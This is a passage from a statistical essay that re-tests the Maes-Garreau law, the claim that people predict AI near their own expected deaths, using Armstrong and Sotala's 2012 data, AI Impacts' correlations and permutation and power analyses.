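Changing the assumed lifespan does not make the predictions fit the end-of-life claim. Among lifespans from 80 to 100, the one most favourable to the claim puts seven of the 37 predictions within five years of the expected death. A lifespan of 75 puts nine there, or 24 per cent, the highest figure for any lifespan from 70 to 100. Whatever age these people expected to reach, at least three-quarters of them did not predict AI near the end of their lives, unless their expectations varied widely and happened to match their predictions.

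### The published test

Armstrong and Sotala's conference paper, published later in 2012, repeats the calculation on a larger set of predictions. In the section "Nerds Don't Get Raptured", they took the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, and subtracted the expected date of death from the predicted date of AI. Twelve predictions, or 22 per cent, put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death, before or after. They concluded that the evidence did not support the law, and in their closing section they called the theory "false in the data we have".

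The number of predictions rose from 37 to 55 between August and the published paper, and the number near zero doubled from six to twelve. Armstrong and Sotala did not comment on the change. They also did not state what lifespan they assumed, how they treated people over 80, or whether they again kept only each person's first prediction.

Judging by the arithmetic, they seem to have put the repeated predictions back. Sotala had found only 46 different people, so a set of 55 must contain repeats unless the researchers had traced more birth years. Adding the 19 repeats to the 37 values gives 56, or 55 if one of the repeats came from a person with no recorded age. Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that Kurzweil, Good, Rodney Brooks, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared in the dataset at least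 twice.

On this reading, the 18 extra predictions included six of the twelve with a gap near zero. One in three of the repeats would then have fallen close to the predictor's expected death, compared with one in six of the first predictions. A prediction like Kurzweil's 2029 forecast, with a gap of +1, would raise the share in this way. That value does not appear on Sotala's list of first predictions. The rise from 16 to 22 per cent could therefore come from a few prolific forecasters whom the paper counted more than once, the problem Sotala had tried to avoid in August. But the researchers may also have found the ages of more predictors, or Armstrong's dates may have replaced others that Sotala had used.

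The difference between the two percentages is too small to mean much. With 37 predictions, a result of 16 per cent is compatible with a true share of about 8 to 31 per cent, and 22 per cent is well inside that range. In both counts, most predictors did not date AI to the end of their lives. Neither count had a figure for how many would do so by chance, so the researchers could not tell whether predictors did so more often than chance would produce.

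The paper's graph of gap against age leaves out every prediction more than thirty years from the predictor's expected death. The same limit would remove 12 of the 37 values in Sotala's list, nine of them from people who predicted AI long after their expected death. Six of the remaining 25 are within five years of zero, so about a quarter of the points on the graph would be near the line, compared with a sixth of the full list. The cropping makes the end-of-life claim look slightly better supported than it is, though Armstrong and Sotala still rejected it.

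The cropping matters more for the within-lifetime claim, because most of the predictions it removes count against that claim. The paper also doesn't give the number of the 55 that fell within the predictor's lifetime. Sotala's count of 31 against 34 stayed in the comments under a blog post, and the published verdict covers only the end-of-life claim. The post itself mixes up the two claims. A note Armstrong added at the top describes the law as people predicting AI "coming before they die", but the evidence it refers to is about predictions that fall just before or after death.

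Armstrong showed the graph in his Singularity Summit talk and said that, if the law were true, there would be "a lot more clumping around zero", but he did not say how much more. He had judged the data by eye, and when a commenter raised formal statistics, he replied that with so little data and so many possible biases they would give only "a spurious feeling of certainty". That was a reasonable worry about data quality, but as a result nobody had worked out how strong a tendency the test could have detected.

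### What the 2014 paper added

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh returned to the test in a journal article, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). Most of the article consists of case studies of five well-known predictions, and a short section summarises the earlier work on timelines. They reported "no evidence" for the Maes-Garreau law and referred readers to the 2012 paper for the analysis. They gave no new count by age and did not repeat the figures of 55 and 22 per cent, so the two papers provide only one test of the law.

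Their definition of the law did change. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea that predictors "always" expect AI just before their own deaths. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues described the law as the idea that predictors "preferentially" date AI just in time to save them. The count of 12 in 55 refutes "always", but it is much weaker evidence against a preference, which might affect one forecaster in ten and would then be hard to detect among 55 data points. The 2014 paper applied the same verdict to this milder claim without further evidence.

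### The rival pattern: AI in 15 to 25 years

Armstrong and Sotala tested the law alongside a second folk belief, that AI is always about two decades away. The supposed motive is that a forecaster who names a date twenty years off gets credit for working on something important and will have retired before anyone can show that the forecast was wrong.

Sotala and Armstrong counted the predictions that AI would arrive 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. These made up 21 of the 62 predictions by people they labelled experts (34 per cent) and 13 of the 33 by people they labelled non-experts (39 per cent). Grace later showed that the labels came from a misread column and did not separate experts from non-experts. Across both groups, 34 of 95 predictions, or 36 per cent, fell in this ten-year window. The graph of the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed looked much the same, which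 Armstrong and Sotala took as a sign that recent forecasters might be making the same mistakes as earlier ones.

The waits are more concentrated than the gaps. A window of about ten years holds 36 per cent of the waits, while the window around the expected death holds 16 or 22 per cent of the gaps. Part of this difference arises because Armstrong chose the window for the waits after seeing the data, which raised the share it held. In his August post he set out to test a stereotype of 20 to 30 years. When he plotted the waits, that range did not quite fit, and he observed that 15 to 25 years would. The later paper described 15 to 25 years as the folk belief.

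The test of the Maes-Garreau law, by contrast, assumed a fixed lifespan. If we vary the lifespan in the same way and pick the most favourable value, 75, the share of predictions in Sotala's list that fall near the predictor's expected death rises from 16 to 24 per cent. The twenty-year pattern still fits more of the predictions, but by a smaller margin.

Descriptions of the result also grew stronger. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala called the count of 21 in 62 "weak evidence" that experts prefer such dates. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues reported a "strong tendency" in the same 95 predictions. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* then cited both a "clear prevalence" of predictions in this range and the lack of support for the law.

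Armstrong's 2016 recount, published on Grace's page, gave weaker evidence of clustering. It sorted the forecasters into AI Impacts' four categories and counted predictions that put AI 10 to 25 years away. These again made up 36 per cent of the total, but the window was 50 per cent wider than the earlier one. The share was 54 per cent among researchers working specifically on human-level AI, 47 per cent among futurists, 27 per cent among other AI researchers and 13 per cent among everyone else. Armstrong warned that the data were extremely sparse. Still, because such predictions were common among enthusiasts and rare among outsiders, the pattern looks more like a set of beliefs shared by one community than a universal rule of forecasting.

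A reader of the 2012 paper had suggested something similar. Perhaps experts since the 1970s had been converging on a particular date around the middle of the century, and the twenty-year cluster appeared because so many people had written about AI recently. The reader thought non-experts might have taken their dates from experts. Armstrong answered that predictors very rarely cited one another and that many forecasts looked like individual guesses. The reader replied that people can influence each other through background reading without citing it. That is true, but it is hard to test from published forecasts alone.

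If forecasters agree on a calendar date for AI, the predicted wait should shrink by one year with every year that passes, but if they habitually say "twenty years", it should stay the same. In its edited version of the dataset, AI Impacts found a correlation of 0.13 between the year of a prediction and the predicted wait. Later forecasters named slightly longer waits, if anything, which favours habit over a shared date. The evidence is thin, because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, and the six made before 1980 all had unusually short waits.

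Either explanation counts against the claim that people predict AI near the end of their own lives. If people writing in the same year shared a predicted date, or habitually said "twenty years", the old and the young would name the same year, however long they expected to live.

The motive of protecting a professional reputation also depends on age. A 60-year-old who predicts AI in fifteen years will be retired by then, while a 30-year-old who names the same date will be 45, with twenty years of career left in which colleagues can remember the mistake. Younger forecasters protecting their reputations would therefore have to name longer waits, as under the Maes-Garreau law, but with retirement in place of death. Armstrong and Sotala counted the waits without regard to age, so they had evidence that many people say "about twenty years" but not that they say it for fear of embarrassment.

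If forecasters habitually answered "twenty years", some predictions would also fall close to the forecaster's death by chance. Armstrong noticed that fifty-year-olds might be slightly more likely than others to place AI just inside their lifetimes, and called it a very weak effect. A fifty-year-old who says "twenty-five years" has a gap of −5, but may not have been thinking about death.

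## What the 2012 counts would look like if age played no part

Armstrong and Sotala rejected the end-of-life claim because only 12 of their 55 predictions, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. But some predictions would fall in that range by chance, even if no forecaster had thought about dying. If chance alone put 5 per cent there, 22 per cent would be strong evidence that some forecasters tie their predictions to their own deaths, but if chance put 25 per cent there, the count would give no reason to suspect this.

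Neither of the 2012 counts came with an estimate of what to expect by chance, and later readers had even less information. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* links the conclusion to a database of 95 predictions, although the test used only 55 of them.

### A question in the comments

In August 2012, a reader of Armstrong's post asked whether Sotala's result was more or less than we would expect if age and prediction were unrelated. The reader suggested testing this by pairing the predictions with the ages at random and seeing what share fell within the "lifetime".

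Sotala promised to have a look. He later answered "Looks roughly like it" and pointed to another comment, apparently the one that listed his 37 gaps and called them evenly distributed. He did not report any random pairing.

His answer was probably right, but an even distribution is the wrong thing to look for. When age plays no part, the gaps usually cluster in the middle of their range, which for AI predictions happens to be close to zero.

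### An even spread as a benchmark

We start with Sotala's own standard and work out how many gaps an even distribution would put near zero. For simplicity, we set aside the eight of the 37 gaps that are 51 years or more, because they stretch the range so far. The other 29 lie between −41 and +34, a span of 76 years counting both ends.

A window of five years either side of zero covers 11 of those 76 years, so an even spread would put about 4 of the 29 gaps inside it (29 × 11/76). Sotala's list has 6. If the gaps fell at random along the span, 6 or more would land in the window about one time in four, so a count of 6 is no evidence of clustering.

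A window of ten years either side of the expected death covers 21 of the 76 years. With an even spread, about 8 gaps would fall in that window, but 14 do. A count that high would occur only about one time in seventy with an even spread. Nine of the 14 are at or before the expected death, which is where the law says predictions should fall. A defender of the end-of-life claim could reasonably argue that Armstrong and Sotala missed the effect because their window was too narrow.

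This benchmark depends on which gaps we set aside. If we kept all 37 and spread them evenly from −41 to +184, chance would put only about 2 within five years of zero, and the 6 on the list would look impressive. A more serious weakness is that we have no reason to expect the gaps in AI forecasts to be spread evenly if the law were false.

### How gaps collect near zero by accident

Suppose everyone predicts AI in about twenty years, which is close to the 15-to-25-year pattern in the 2012 data. If people expect to live to 80, everyone between 55 and 65 then has a gap within five years of zero, and everyone between 50 and 70 has a gap within ten. A sample made up mostly of senior academics would seem to strongly confirm the end-of-life claim, even though they all gave the same answer regardless of age.

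The effect can occur even when people give different answers. A gap is the sum of an age and a wait, minus a constant, and sums of unrelated numbers cluster in the middle. Two dice, for example, add up to seven more often than to two or twelve because more combinations produce seven.

To show how large this effect could be, we can take hypothetical forecasters whose ages run evenly from 30 to 70 and whose waits run evenly from 10 to 50 years, with no connection between the two. The 41 possible ages and 41 possible waits make 1,681 equally likely combinations. With an assumed lifespan of 80, the gaps run from −40 to +40, nearly the same range as the 29 gaps in Sotala's list. The gap is within five years of zero in 421 combinations (25 per cent) and within ten years in 751 (45 per cent).

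| Gaps near zero, out of 29 | Sotala's list | Even spread | Imaginary forecasters, age unrelated to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within five years | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Within ten years | 14 | 8 | 13 |

The imaginary forecasters match the real list closely, and the apparent excess within ten years disappears.

The result depends on the ages and waits we assume, and we chose round numbers. The middle of our range of waits is realistic, since AI Impacts found a median wait of 30 years in its edited version of the dataset. The middle of our age range, 50, is a guess. If we assume everyone was ten years younger, the expected counts become 6 and 11, still close to the 6 and 14 on the list.

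To extend this estimate to the full counts, we assume that the eight very long forecasts would never fall near the predictor's expected death. We would then expect about 7 of the 37 predictions, or 20 per cent, to fall within five years of it by chance, and Sotala found 6. The same rate would give 11 of the 55 predictions in the published paper, where Armstrong and Sotala found 12. On this rough estimate, both 2012 counts are close to what we would expect if age played no part.

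### Shuffling the waits

The actual ages and waits would make a better benchmark than imaginary ones. The LessWrong reader's suggestion amounts to a permutation test, a standard statistical method that reshuffles the data.

*Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024) introduces the method with an experiment that the statistician Ronald Fisher described in 1935. A colleague claimed to be able to taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, and served them in random order. There are 70 ways to choose which four cups had the milk first, so a colleague who was guessing would have a 1 in 70 chance of getting every cup right. A perfect score would therefore have a p-value of 1/70, where the p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one when there is no effect.

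The test randomly reassigns the waits in the AI predictions among the forecasters, leaving the ages and waits themselves unchanged. We compute the new gaps, count those near zero, and repeat this many times. The average count is the chance benchmark, and the p-value is the share of random arrangements with a count at least as high as the real one.

In an invented example, five people aged 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 predict that AI will arrive in 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 years, respectively. If they all expect to live to 80, the gap between AI's predicted arrival and expected death is zero for each of them, and the group fits the end-of-life claim perfectly.

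Now shuffle the waits. One possible result gives the same five people waits of 30, 40, 10, 50 and 20 years. Their gaps become −20, 0, −20, +30 and +10, so only the 40-year-old still fits. Each person has a one in five chance of drawing the wait that suits their age, so on average one of the five gaps is zero. There are 120 ways to deal out the waits, few enough to count them all:

| Number of people with a gap of zero | Arrangements (of 120) |
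|---|---|
| 0 | 44 |
| 1 | 45 |
| 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 |

(Four is impossible, because once four people have the wait that suits them, the fifth gets the only one left.)

Only one of the 120 arrangements puts all five gaps at zero, so the perfect match has a p-value of 1/120, or less than 1 per cent. A match of two people out of five would be much weaker evidence. The share would be 40 per cent, nearly double the 22 per cent in the 2012 paper, but 31 of the 120 arrangements match at least two people.

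In the toy case, when the waits are assigned at random, an average of 60 per cent of the predicted dates fall at or before the forecaster's expected death. That would satisfy Kelly's claim about "most" predictions, even though nobody's age affected their forecast.

With 37 people there are about 10⁴³ possible arrangements, too many to list. Ritzwoller and colleagues explain that a random sample still gives a valid p-value if it includes the real arrangement. A thousand shuffles would be plenty here, and a computer could run them in seconds. The data have been public since Armstrong released them in August 2012, but neither he nor Sotala reported running this test.

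The guarantee holds only if every arrangement is equally likely when age has no effect. This could fail for the 2012 data because forecasters' habits changed over time. The six forecasts made before 1980 all named short waits, and AI Impacts put the probability of that happening by chance at 1.6 per cent. If those early forecasters were unusually young, their short waits could hide a real tendency for younger people to name longer waits. If they were unusually old, their short waits could create a false appearance of that tendency. Shuffling waits only among people who wrote in the same period would solve the problem, but the groups would be small.

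A shuffle also can't show whether forecasters as a whole are too optimistic. If all five people in the toy case said "ten years", all of them would expect to live to see AI, but every shuffle would produce the same gaps. The test would correctly find no effect of age, but it couldn't show whether a shared wish had led everyone to name an early date.

Even with the right benchmark, 55 predictions are too few to reliably detect a moderate effect. Suppose chance puts 20 per cent of predictions near the forecaster's expected death, and one forecaster in ten deliberately chooses a date there. The expected count then rises from 11 to about 15. A count would need to reach about 17 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, which would happen only a little more than one time in three in a study of this size. The published count of 12 is therefore good evidence against a strong tendency, but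 it is compatible with the milder preference that Armstrong and colleagues described in 2014.

### The assumed lifespan and the window

The next table counts Sotala's 37 gaps again using different lifespans and windows. These counts may also be off by one or two. If the 29 central gaps were spread evenly, the three columns would contain about 4, 8 and 4.

| Assumed age at death | Within five years, either side | Within ten years, either side | In the last ten years of life |
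|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| 80 | 6 | 14 | 9 |
| 85 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| 90 | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| 100 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The count of 14 gaps that looked like evidence for the law depends heavily on assuming a lifespan of 80. At 85 the count drops to 9, about what an even spread would give. Counts are generally higher for lifespans between 75 and 90 because these put the zero point within the densest group of gaps, the 16 of 37 between −12 and +11. The gaps would also cluster if forecasters' ages were unrelated to how long they expected to wait for AI, so the cluster doesn't show that they had their deaths in mind.

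Assuming the same lifespan for everybody is also unrealistic. According to the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, based on US death rates in 2023, an American man of 50 can expect to live to 79.9, almost exactly the 80 Sotala used. But a man of 70 can expect to live to 84.7, and a man of 80 to 88.5. For women of the same ages, the figures are 83.5, 86.8 and 89.8. Assuming a lifespan of 80 therefore makes the gaps of older forecasters too large, so some who expected to live to see AI appear to have expected to miss it.

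The distortion is worst for people over 80, whom Sotala assumed would die at their current age. Their gap is then the number of years until they expect AI, so they count as expecting to die before it arrives unless they predict it immediately. An 82-year-old man who expected AI in six years would have a gap of +6. On the 2023 table he has about seven and a half years left, which would make his gap about −1.5.

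The table also implies that, under the end-of-life claim, the predicted wait should fall by less than one year for each extra year of age. A man's remaining years drop from 47.5 at age 30 to 14.7 at age 70, or about 0.8 years for each year of age, because anyone who has survived to 70 has already avoided many earlier causes of death. With a fixed lifespan, the wait would fall by exactly one year for each year of age, so a test for a slope of exactly −1 would use a slightly steeper line than the claim requires.

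Lifespans have also lengthened since the first AI forecasts. The Social Security Administration's *Period Life Expectancy* (2024) records that a man of 65 had 12.8 years left in 1950, taking him to about 78. The 2023 table gives a man of the same age 18.1 years, taking him to 83. This five-year difference equals the margin Armstrong and Sotala allowed on each side of zero.

The law depends on how long each forecaster expected to live, which life tables can't show because they describe averages. In 2011, an online community interested in the singularity polled its members. The median respondent was 25, and the median date for the singularity was 2080. Someone who matched both medians and expected to live to 80 would have a gap of +14. One participant objected that "lifetime" should mean the longest typical lifetime, and gave 95 as an age many people reach. The gap would then be −1, a near-perfect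 fit. The poll also shows why a sample needs a wide range of ages. Half of the respondents were between 21 and 30, so shuffling their waits would hardly change their gaps, and the age pattern would be difficult to test however many people answered.

The window treats dates just before and just after a person's expected death alike, but someone who hopes that AI will save them gains nothing if it arrives after they die. Of the six near-zero gaps on Sotala's list, three are at or before the expected death (−5, 0 and 0) and three are after it (+2, +3 and +3). Counting only the first group reduces the share from 16 to 8 per cent. But this stricter count depends on the assumed lifespan of 80, and a lifespan a few years longer would put all three of the later dates within the lifetime. It would be fairer to count both groups and compare the total with that from a shuffle using the same window.

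### Repeated predictions and people who said "never"

Counting the same person more than once can create the pattern that the end-of-life claim requires. A forecaster born in 1950 might predict at age 40 that AI will arrive in 2030, and repeat that date at 50 and 60. Her waits are 40, 30 and 20 years, so they fall by one year for each year she ages. With a lifespan of 80, she would die in 2030, so the gap between her predicted date and her death is zero all three times. A dataset that includes all three predictions would contain three apparent confirmations, though she may have chosen 2030 for reasons unrelated to her death.

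An ordinary shuffle makes this worse, because it treats her three statements as coming from three independent people, which exaggerates how surprising the match is. Sotala's list of first predictions avoids the problem, but the published count of 55 probably doesn't, so its 12 near-zero predictions are weaker evidence for the law than 12 predictions from different people would be. AI Impacts used a looser rule than Sotala's, removing predictions that the same person made less than ten years apart, and this would still keep all three of hers.

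Leaving out people who said AI would never arrive also raises the percentages. If ten of them joined Sotala's count of first predictions, the share who expected AI within their lifetimes would fall from 41 to 34 per cent, even though the other 46 predictions stayed the same. The share who expected AI within five years of their death would also fall.

Changes in how sceptics express their doubts can also change the figures. Armstrong thought recent doubters were a little less likely than early ones to call AI impossible and more likely to say it was a century or two away. Unlike a claim of impossibility, that answer enters the count, with a large positive gap.

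A shuffle can include the people who said "never" by treating that answer as an infinitely long wait and reassigning it at random along with the others. The observed share near zero and the share expected by chance then both fall, so the comparison between them changes much less than the raw percentage does. Including these people would also show whether older people were more likely than younger ones to say that AI would never come, which the 2012 counts could not show.

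## AI Impacts' 2015 correlation between age and predicted wait

In 2015, AI Impacts calculated the correlation between age and predicted wait in the MIRI dataset. It had first cut the dataset from 95 entries to 65 and replaced Armstrong's "median" dates with its own. It did not repeat the 2012 counts on the cleaned data, so the correlation is its only test of whether predicted wait is related to age.

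### From 95 entries to 65

AI Impacts removed the summary results of large surveys, because a survey median is a different kind of evidence from one person's public statement. It deleted duplicates of the same prediction from different sources, and predictions that one person had made less than ten years apart. It also dropped entries that did not seem to be about general AI, and some data that appeared to have been collected in a biased way. Since it added a few predictions missing from the original, it must have removed more than thirty. The last sheet of its spreadsheet lists the deleted entries, most of them with a reason.

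AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives two examples of biased collection. Kurzweil had bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the original dataset included Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but not Kapor's. It also included several 70-year forecasts from a group whose members apparently had to choose between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". The dataset recorded everyone who chose the first answer as predicting a 70-year wait and omitted the others.

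The 70-year entries are a particular problem for a test of age. A 25-year-old and a 65-year-old who gave the same answer would both be recorded as expecting a 70-year wait, even if one expected AI in ten years and the other in sixty. Such entries pull a correlation towards zero, so the test is fairer without them.

The cleaning hardly changed the typical forecast. The median of Armstrong's dates stayed at 2030, and their mean rose from 2040 to 2046.

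In May 2016 Grace traced the mistaken expert labels in the 2012 paper to the category "expert authority", which describes how a forecaster arrived at a date. The mistake undermines the finding that experts and non-experts make similar predictions, but not the tests of age, which did not use the labels.

### Two dates in place of one

Armstrong had turned each statement into a single date. AI Impacts recorded one or two dates for each. The "maximum improbable year" is the latest year at which the statement implies AI is less likely than not to exist. The "minimum probable year" is the earliest year at which it implies AI is more likely than not to exist.

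| Statement | Maximum improbable year | Minimum probable year |
|---|---|---|
| AI will arrive in about 2045 | 2045 | 2045 |
| AI will not be here by 2080 | 2080 | none |
| I disagree that we will have AI in 2050 | 2050 | none |
| AI will obviously exist before 3000 | none | 3000 |

This method removes the need to guess whether a phrase describes a range or a deadline, but it can produce dates much later than the person expects AI. Someone who thinks AI will obviously exist before 3000 may expect it in 2040. A person who expects AI by 2020 and agrees that it will exist in 2060 gets a minimum probable year of 2060. AI Impacts therefore treats these dates as upper limits on when people think AI becomes more likely than not. For a test of age, the gap between the recorded and expected dates is noise, since it depends on which year the conversation happened to be about.

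AI Impacts does not specify which of the two dates it used for the correlation with age, but it was probably the minimum probable year. The graph in AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* shows that the group used that date for a companion correlation between the year of a prediction and the predicted wait, and both correlations come from the same sheet of its spreadsheet. If the test did use the minimum probable year, it left out people who only named a year by which AI would not exist. Kapor's side of the bet has no minimum probable year, so he would be left out again even after AI Impacts had corrected the record.

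The number of people behind the correlation is also uncertain, but it can't be much more than 65. It is probably smaller, because the test needs a birth year for each forecaster. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala could estimate a life expectancy for only 55 of the 95 original predictions. The same proportion of 65 people would be about 38, and Sotala's list of first predictions had 37 people. AI Impacts may have looked up more birth years, so we use both 65 and 38 below.

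### The result

AI Impacts found a correlation of *r* = −0.017 between age and predicted wait. The coefficient *r* runs from −1 to +1. It is −1 if the points on a graph of wait against age lie exactly on a falling straight line, and about 0 if the wait has no tendency to rise or fall with age. Older people therefore predicted slightly shorter waits, as the end-of-life claim requires, but the effect is tiny. If the standard deviation is 15 years for age and 45 years for wait, a forecaster who is ten years older would on average predict a wait only six months shorter.

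In its page on the law, AI Impacts concluded that any effect on predictions of human-level AI "is very weak, or is being masked by some other effect", but left open the possibility that the law holds for uploading. Its June 2015 summary, *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, similarly concluded that the law probably does not affect these predictions substantially. By 2017, AI Impacts had dropped this caution and wrote in a guide to its own pages that the law "is not true", without citing new evidence.

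The group's dataset page presents the correlation as evidence against a bias to predict AI "within your existing lifespan". That bias is closer to the within-lifetime claim, but a flat relation between age and predicted wait is evidence only against the end-of-life claim.

### Why a correlation is a sharper test than a count

If forecasters all aimed for the year of their own death but missed, early or late, with a standard deviation of 20 years, about 20 per cent of their predictions would fall within five years of it. The rough estimate of chance for the 2012 data, which assumes that age has no influence, is also about 20 per cent.

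A count of near misses therefore can't distinguish the groups, and the 22 per cent that Armstrong and Sotala found is compatible with either. But if ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, the correlation *r* is about −0.60 in the first group and 0 in the second.

The count is weak because it reduces each prediction to a yes or no, so a miss of six years counts the same as a miss of sixty. A correlation uses the length of every predicted wait and needs no assumed lifespan. It also has a built-in benchmark, since *r* should be about 0 when age plays no part.

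### How strong a tendency the test could miss

A result near zero is informative only if the law would have produced something else. To find out what it would have produced, we can write the end-of-life claim with some random error:

*h = L − a + error*

Here *h* is the predicted wait, *L* the assumed age at death and *a* the forecaster's age. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the ages and *e* that of the error, which we call the scatter, and suppose that the error is unrelated to age. The covariance of age and wait is then −*s*², because the wait falls by one year for each year of age. The variance of the waits is *s*² + *e*². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives:

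*r = −s² / (s × √(s² + e²)) = −s / √(s² + e²)*

With no scatter in the predictions, *r* is −1. As the scatter grows, *r* moves towards 0, even though the average 30-year-old still predicts a wait forty years longer than the average 70-year-old.

AI Impacts does not report the spread of ages, so we assume a standard deviation of 15 years, about what we would get if the forecasters' ages ran evenly from 25 to 75. With 65 forecasters, the 95 per cent confidence interval around −0.017 runs from about −0.26 to +0.23. With 38 forecasters, it runs from about −0.33 to +0.30. The table compares these ranges with the correlations we would expect if the law held.

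| Scatter around the expected death | Correlation under the law | Inside the interval for 65 people? | Inside the interval for 38 people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | −0.83 | no | no |
| 20 years | −0.60 | no | no |
| 45 years | −0.32 | no | yes |
| 60 years | −0.24 | yes | yes |

Whichever count of forecasters is correct, the result rules out a tight version of the law, in which most forecasters predict AI within ten or twenty years of the end of their lives. That pattern would have produced a strongly negative correlation between age and predicted wait.

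A weaker version of the law is harder to rule out. If the true correlation were −0.24, a study of 65 people would find a statistically significant result only about half the time, and a study of 38 people about 30% of the time.

Sotala's data suggest which row of the table is most relevant. Under the equation above, the error equals the gap between the predicted date and the expected death, so the spread of the gaps shows how loose the law would have to be. The standard deviation of Sotala's 37 gaps is about 45 years. A law that loose is excluded if AI Impacts had 65 ages but just survives if it had 38, so the result depends on the missing number of ages. AI Impacts' recoded dates may also be more scattered than the ones Sotala used, which would make the law harder to exclude.

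This much scatter would not be surprising even if forecasters did have their deaths in mind, because they differ in how long they expect to live and often predict different events. Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, observed that some people meant almost perfect replicas of humans, while others meant software that could undercut a human worker without resembling one.

The equation also assumes that everyone follows the law. If half of the forecasters choose the exact year of their expected death, the other half ignore their age, and all the waits together have a standard deviation of 45 years, *r* would be about −0.17, which is inside both intervals. If only one forecaster in ten follows the law, *r* would be about −0.03, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a dataset of this size. The correlation is therefore strong evidence against a general tendency to predict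 AI at the end of one's own life, but almost no evidence about whether a minority of forecasters do so.

### The effect of very distant dates

The standard deviation of Sotala's gaps is 45 years, but it drops to about 35 without one person, whose predicted date fell 184 years after their expected death. Correlations are also sensitive to outliers because the calculation squares each distance from the average, so one very long wait can outweigh dozens of ordinary ones.

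AI Impacts' version of the dataset contains some very distant dates. The median of its minimum probable years is 2037 but the mean is 2067, and the group called the means "fairly meaningless" because a few extreme values affect them so much. Grace left one forecast off her chart, a 2012 prediction that AI would arrive in 3012.

It is unclear whether the correlation included this thousand-year wait. Sotala's list contains no gap close to that size, so the 2012 files may not have included the forecaster's age, but AI Impacts could have added it. An invented example shows how much such an entry could distort the correlation. Suppose 64 forecasters, with an average age of 50 and a standard deviation of 15 years, all expect to live to 80 and predict AI in the year they reach that age. The correlation between their ages and predicted waits is −1. We then add one person who predicts a wait of a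 thousand years.

| Age of the added person | Ordinary correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | −0.24 | −1.00 |
| 50 | −0.12 | −0.98 |
| 65 | 0.00 | −0.94 |

If the added person is 65, the correlation disappears, even though the other 64 people fit the law perfectly. A distant date from a young person creates a negative correlation where none exists, and a distant date from an old person can hide a real one.

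The last column uses Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each age and each wait with its position in order. The longest wait becomes number 65 whether it is 90 years or a thousand, so the outlier hardly affects the result. Ranks also suit AI forecasts because they don't depend on fine differences between rough dates. People who think AI will never arrive can be ranked as tied for the longest wait, whereas an ordinary correlation can't include an infinite wait.

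AI Impacts reports only *r*, presumably the Pearson correlation. A rank correlation on the same data would be a simple improvement, but it would not measure how quickly waits fall with age. That would require fitting a line to the graphed points, preferably by a method that limits the influence of extreme ones.

### Two ways the data could mask the law

AI Impacts did not say what effect might be masking the law, but its findings suggest two candidates. One is that researchers working specifically on human-level AI predicted it sooner than other AI researchers did. Among predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts found a median date of 2033 for the first group and 2051 for the second. If the first group was also younger, as people at the Singularity Institute had suggested, younger people would tend to predict shorter waits for reasons unrelated to their life expectancy, which would offset any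 tendency for them to predict longer ones.

The offset is probably too small to hide the full effect the law predicts. If the two groups were equally large, and one was ten years younger on average and predicted waits 18 years shorter, the offset would hide a fall in the wait of about a quarter of a year for each year of age. The claim that people predict AI near the end of their lives implies a fall of about a full year.

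The other possible explanation is the selection bias that also weakened Kelly's chart. People who expect a long wait seldom publish a prediction. AI Impacts gives the example of ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect AI before 2050 will mention it.

If the end-of-life claim were true, this would mainly remove young people. In 2010, a forecaster under 40 who expected to live to 80 and followed the law would have placed AI after 2050. If these forecasts went unrecorded, the standard deviation of the ages would fall from about 15 to about 10 years. With a scatter of 20 years, the expected correlation would weaken from −0.60 to −0.45. That is still well outside both intervals, so this effect couldn't explain why the data don't fit a tight law, but it makes a loose one even harder to detect.

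AI Impacts estimated the size of this publication effect by comparing public statements with surveys of similar people. In interviews by the writer Alexander Kruel, the median date among AI researchers was 2062, against 2051 in comparable public statements. Among researchers working on human-level AI, the interview median was 2031, two years earlier than in public statements. Across seven such comparisons, roughly half of the surveys gave later dates than the public statements and the rest gave about the same dates. The overall difference was on the order of a decade. These comparisons are rough because AI Impacts matched the groups by hand and some groups contained very few people.

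## Age and career length in surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2026

Survey organisers can reduce the selection bias in published predictions by choosing a group first and asking everyone in it the same question. Since 2016, several teams have done this with researchers who publish at the leading machine-learning conferences.

Their surveys also ask for probabilities instead of a single year, as the critic of Kelly's chart advised. Half of the respondents usually name the years by which AI has a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of arriving. The other half give the probability that it will arrive within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. The organisers fit a curve to each person's three answers and use the year when it reaches 50 per cent as that person's predicted date.

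The published analyses are limited because they use career length in place of age. This works fairly well if the organisers count from a fixed point in early adulthood, because most people finish a first degree or start a PhD at a similar age. Someone who did so ten years earlier than a colleague is probably about ten years older and, under the end-of-life claim, should predict a wait about ten years shorter. Time spent in one branch of AI is a poorer substitute, because a 55-year-old physicist may have moved into machine learning only five years ago.

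The forecasts are out of date because AI has advanced quickly since researchers made most of them. They are useful here only for checking whether older researchers predict different dates from younger ones.

### Career length in 2016 and 2019

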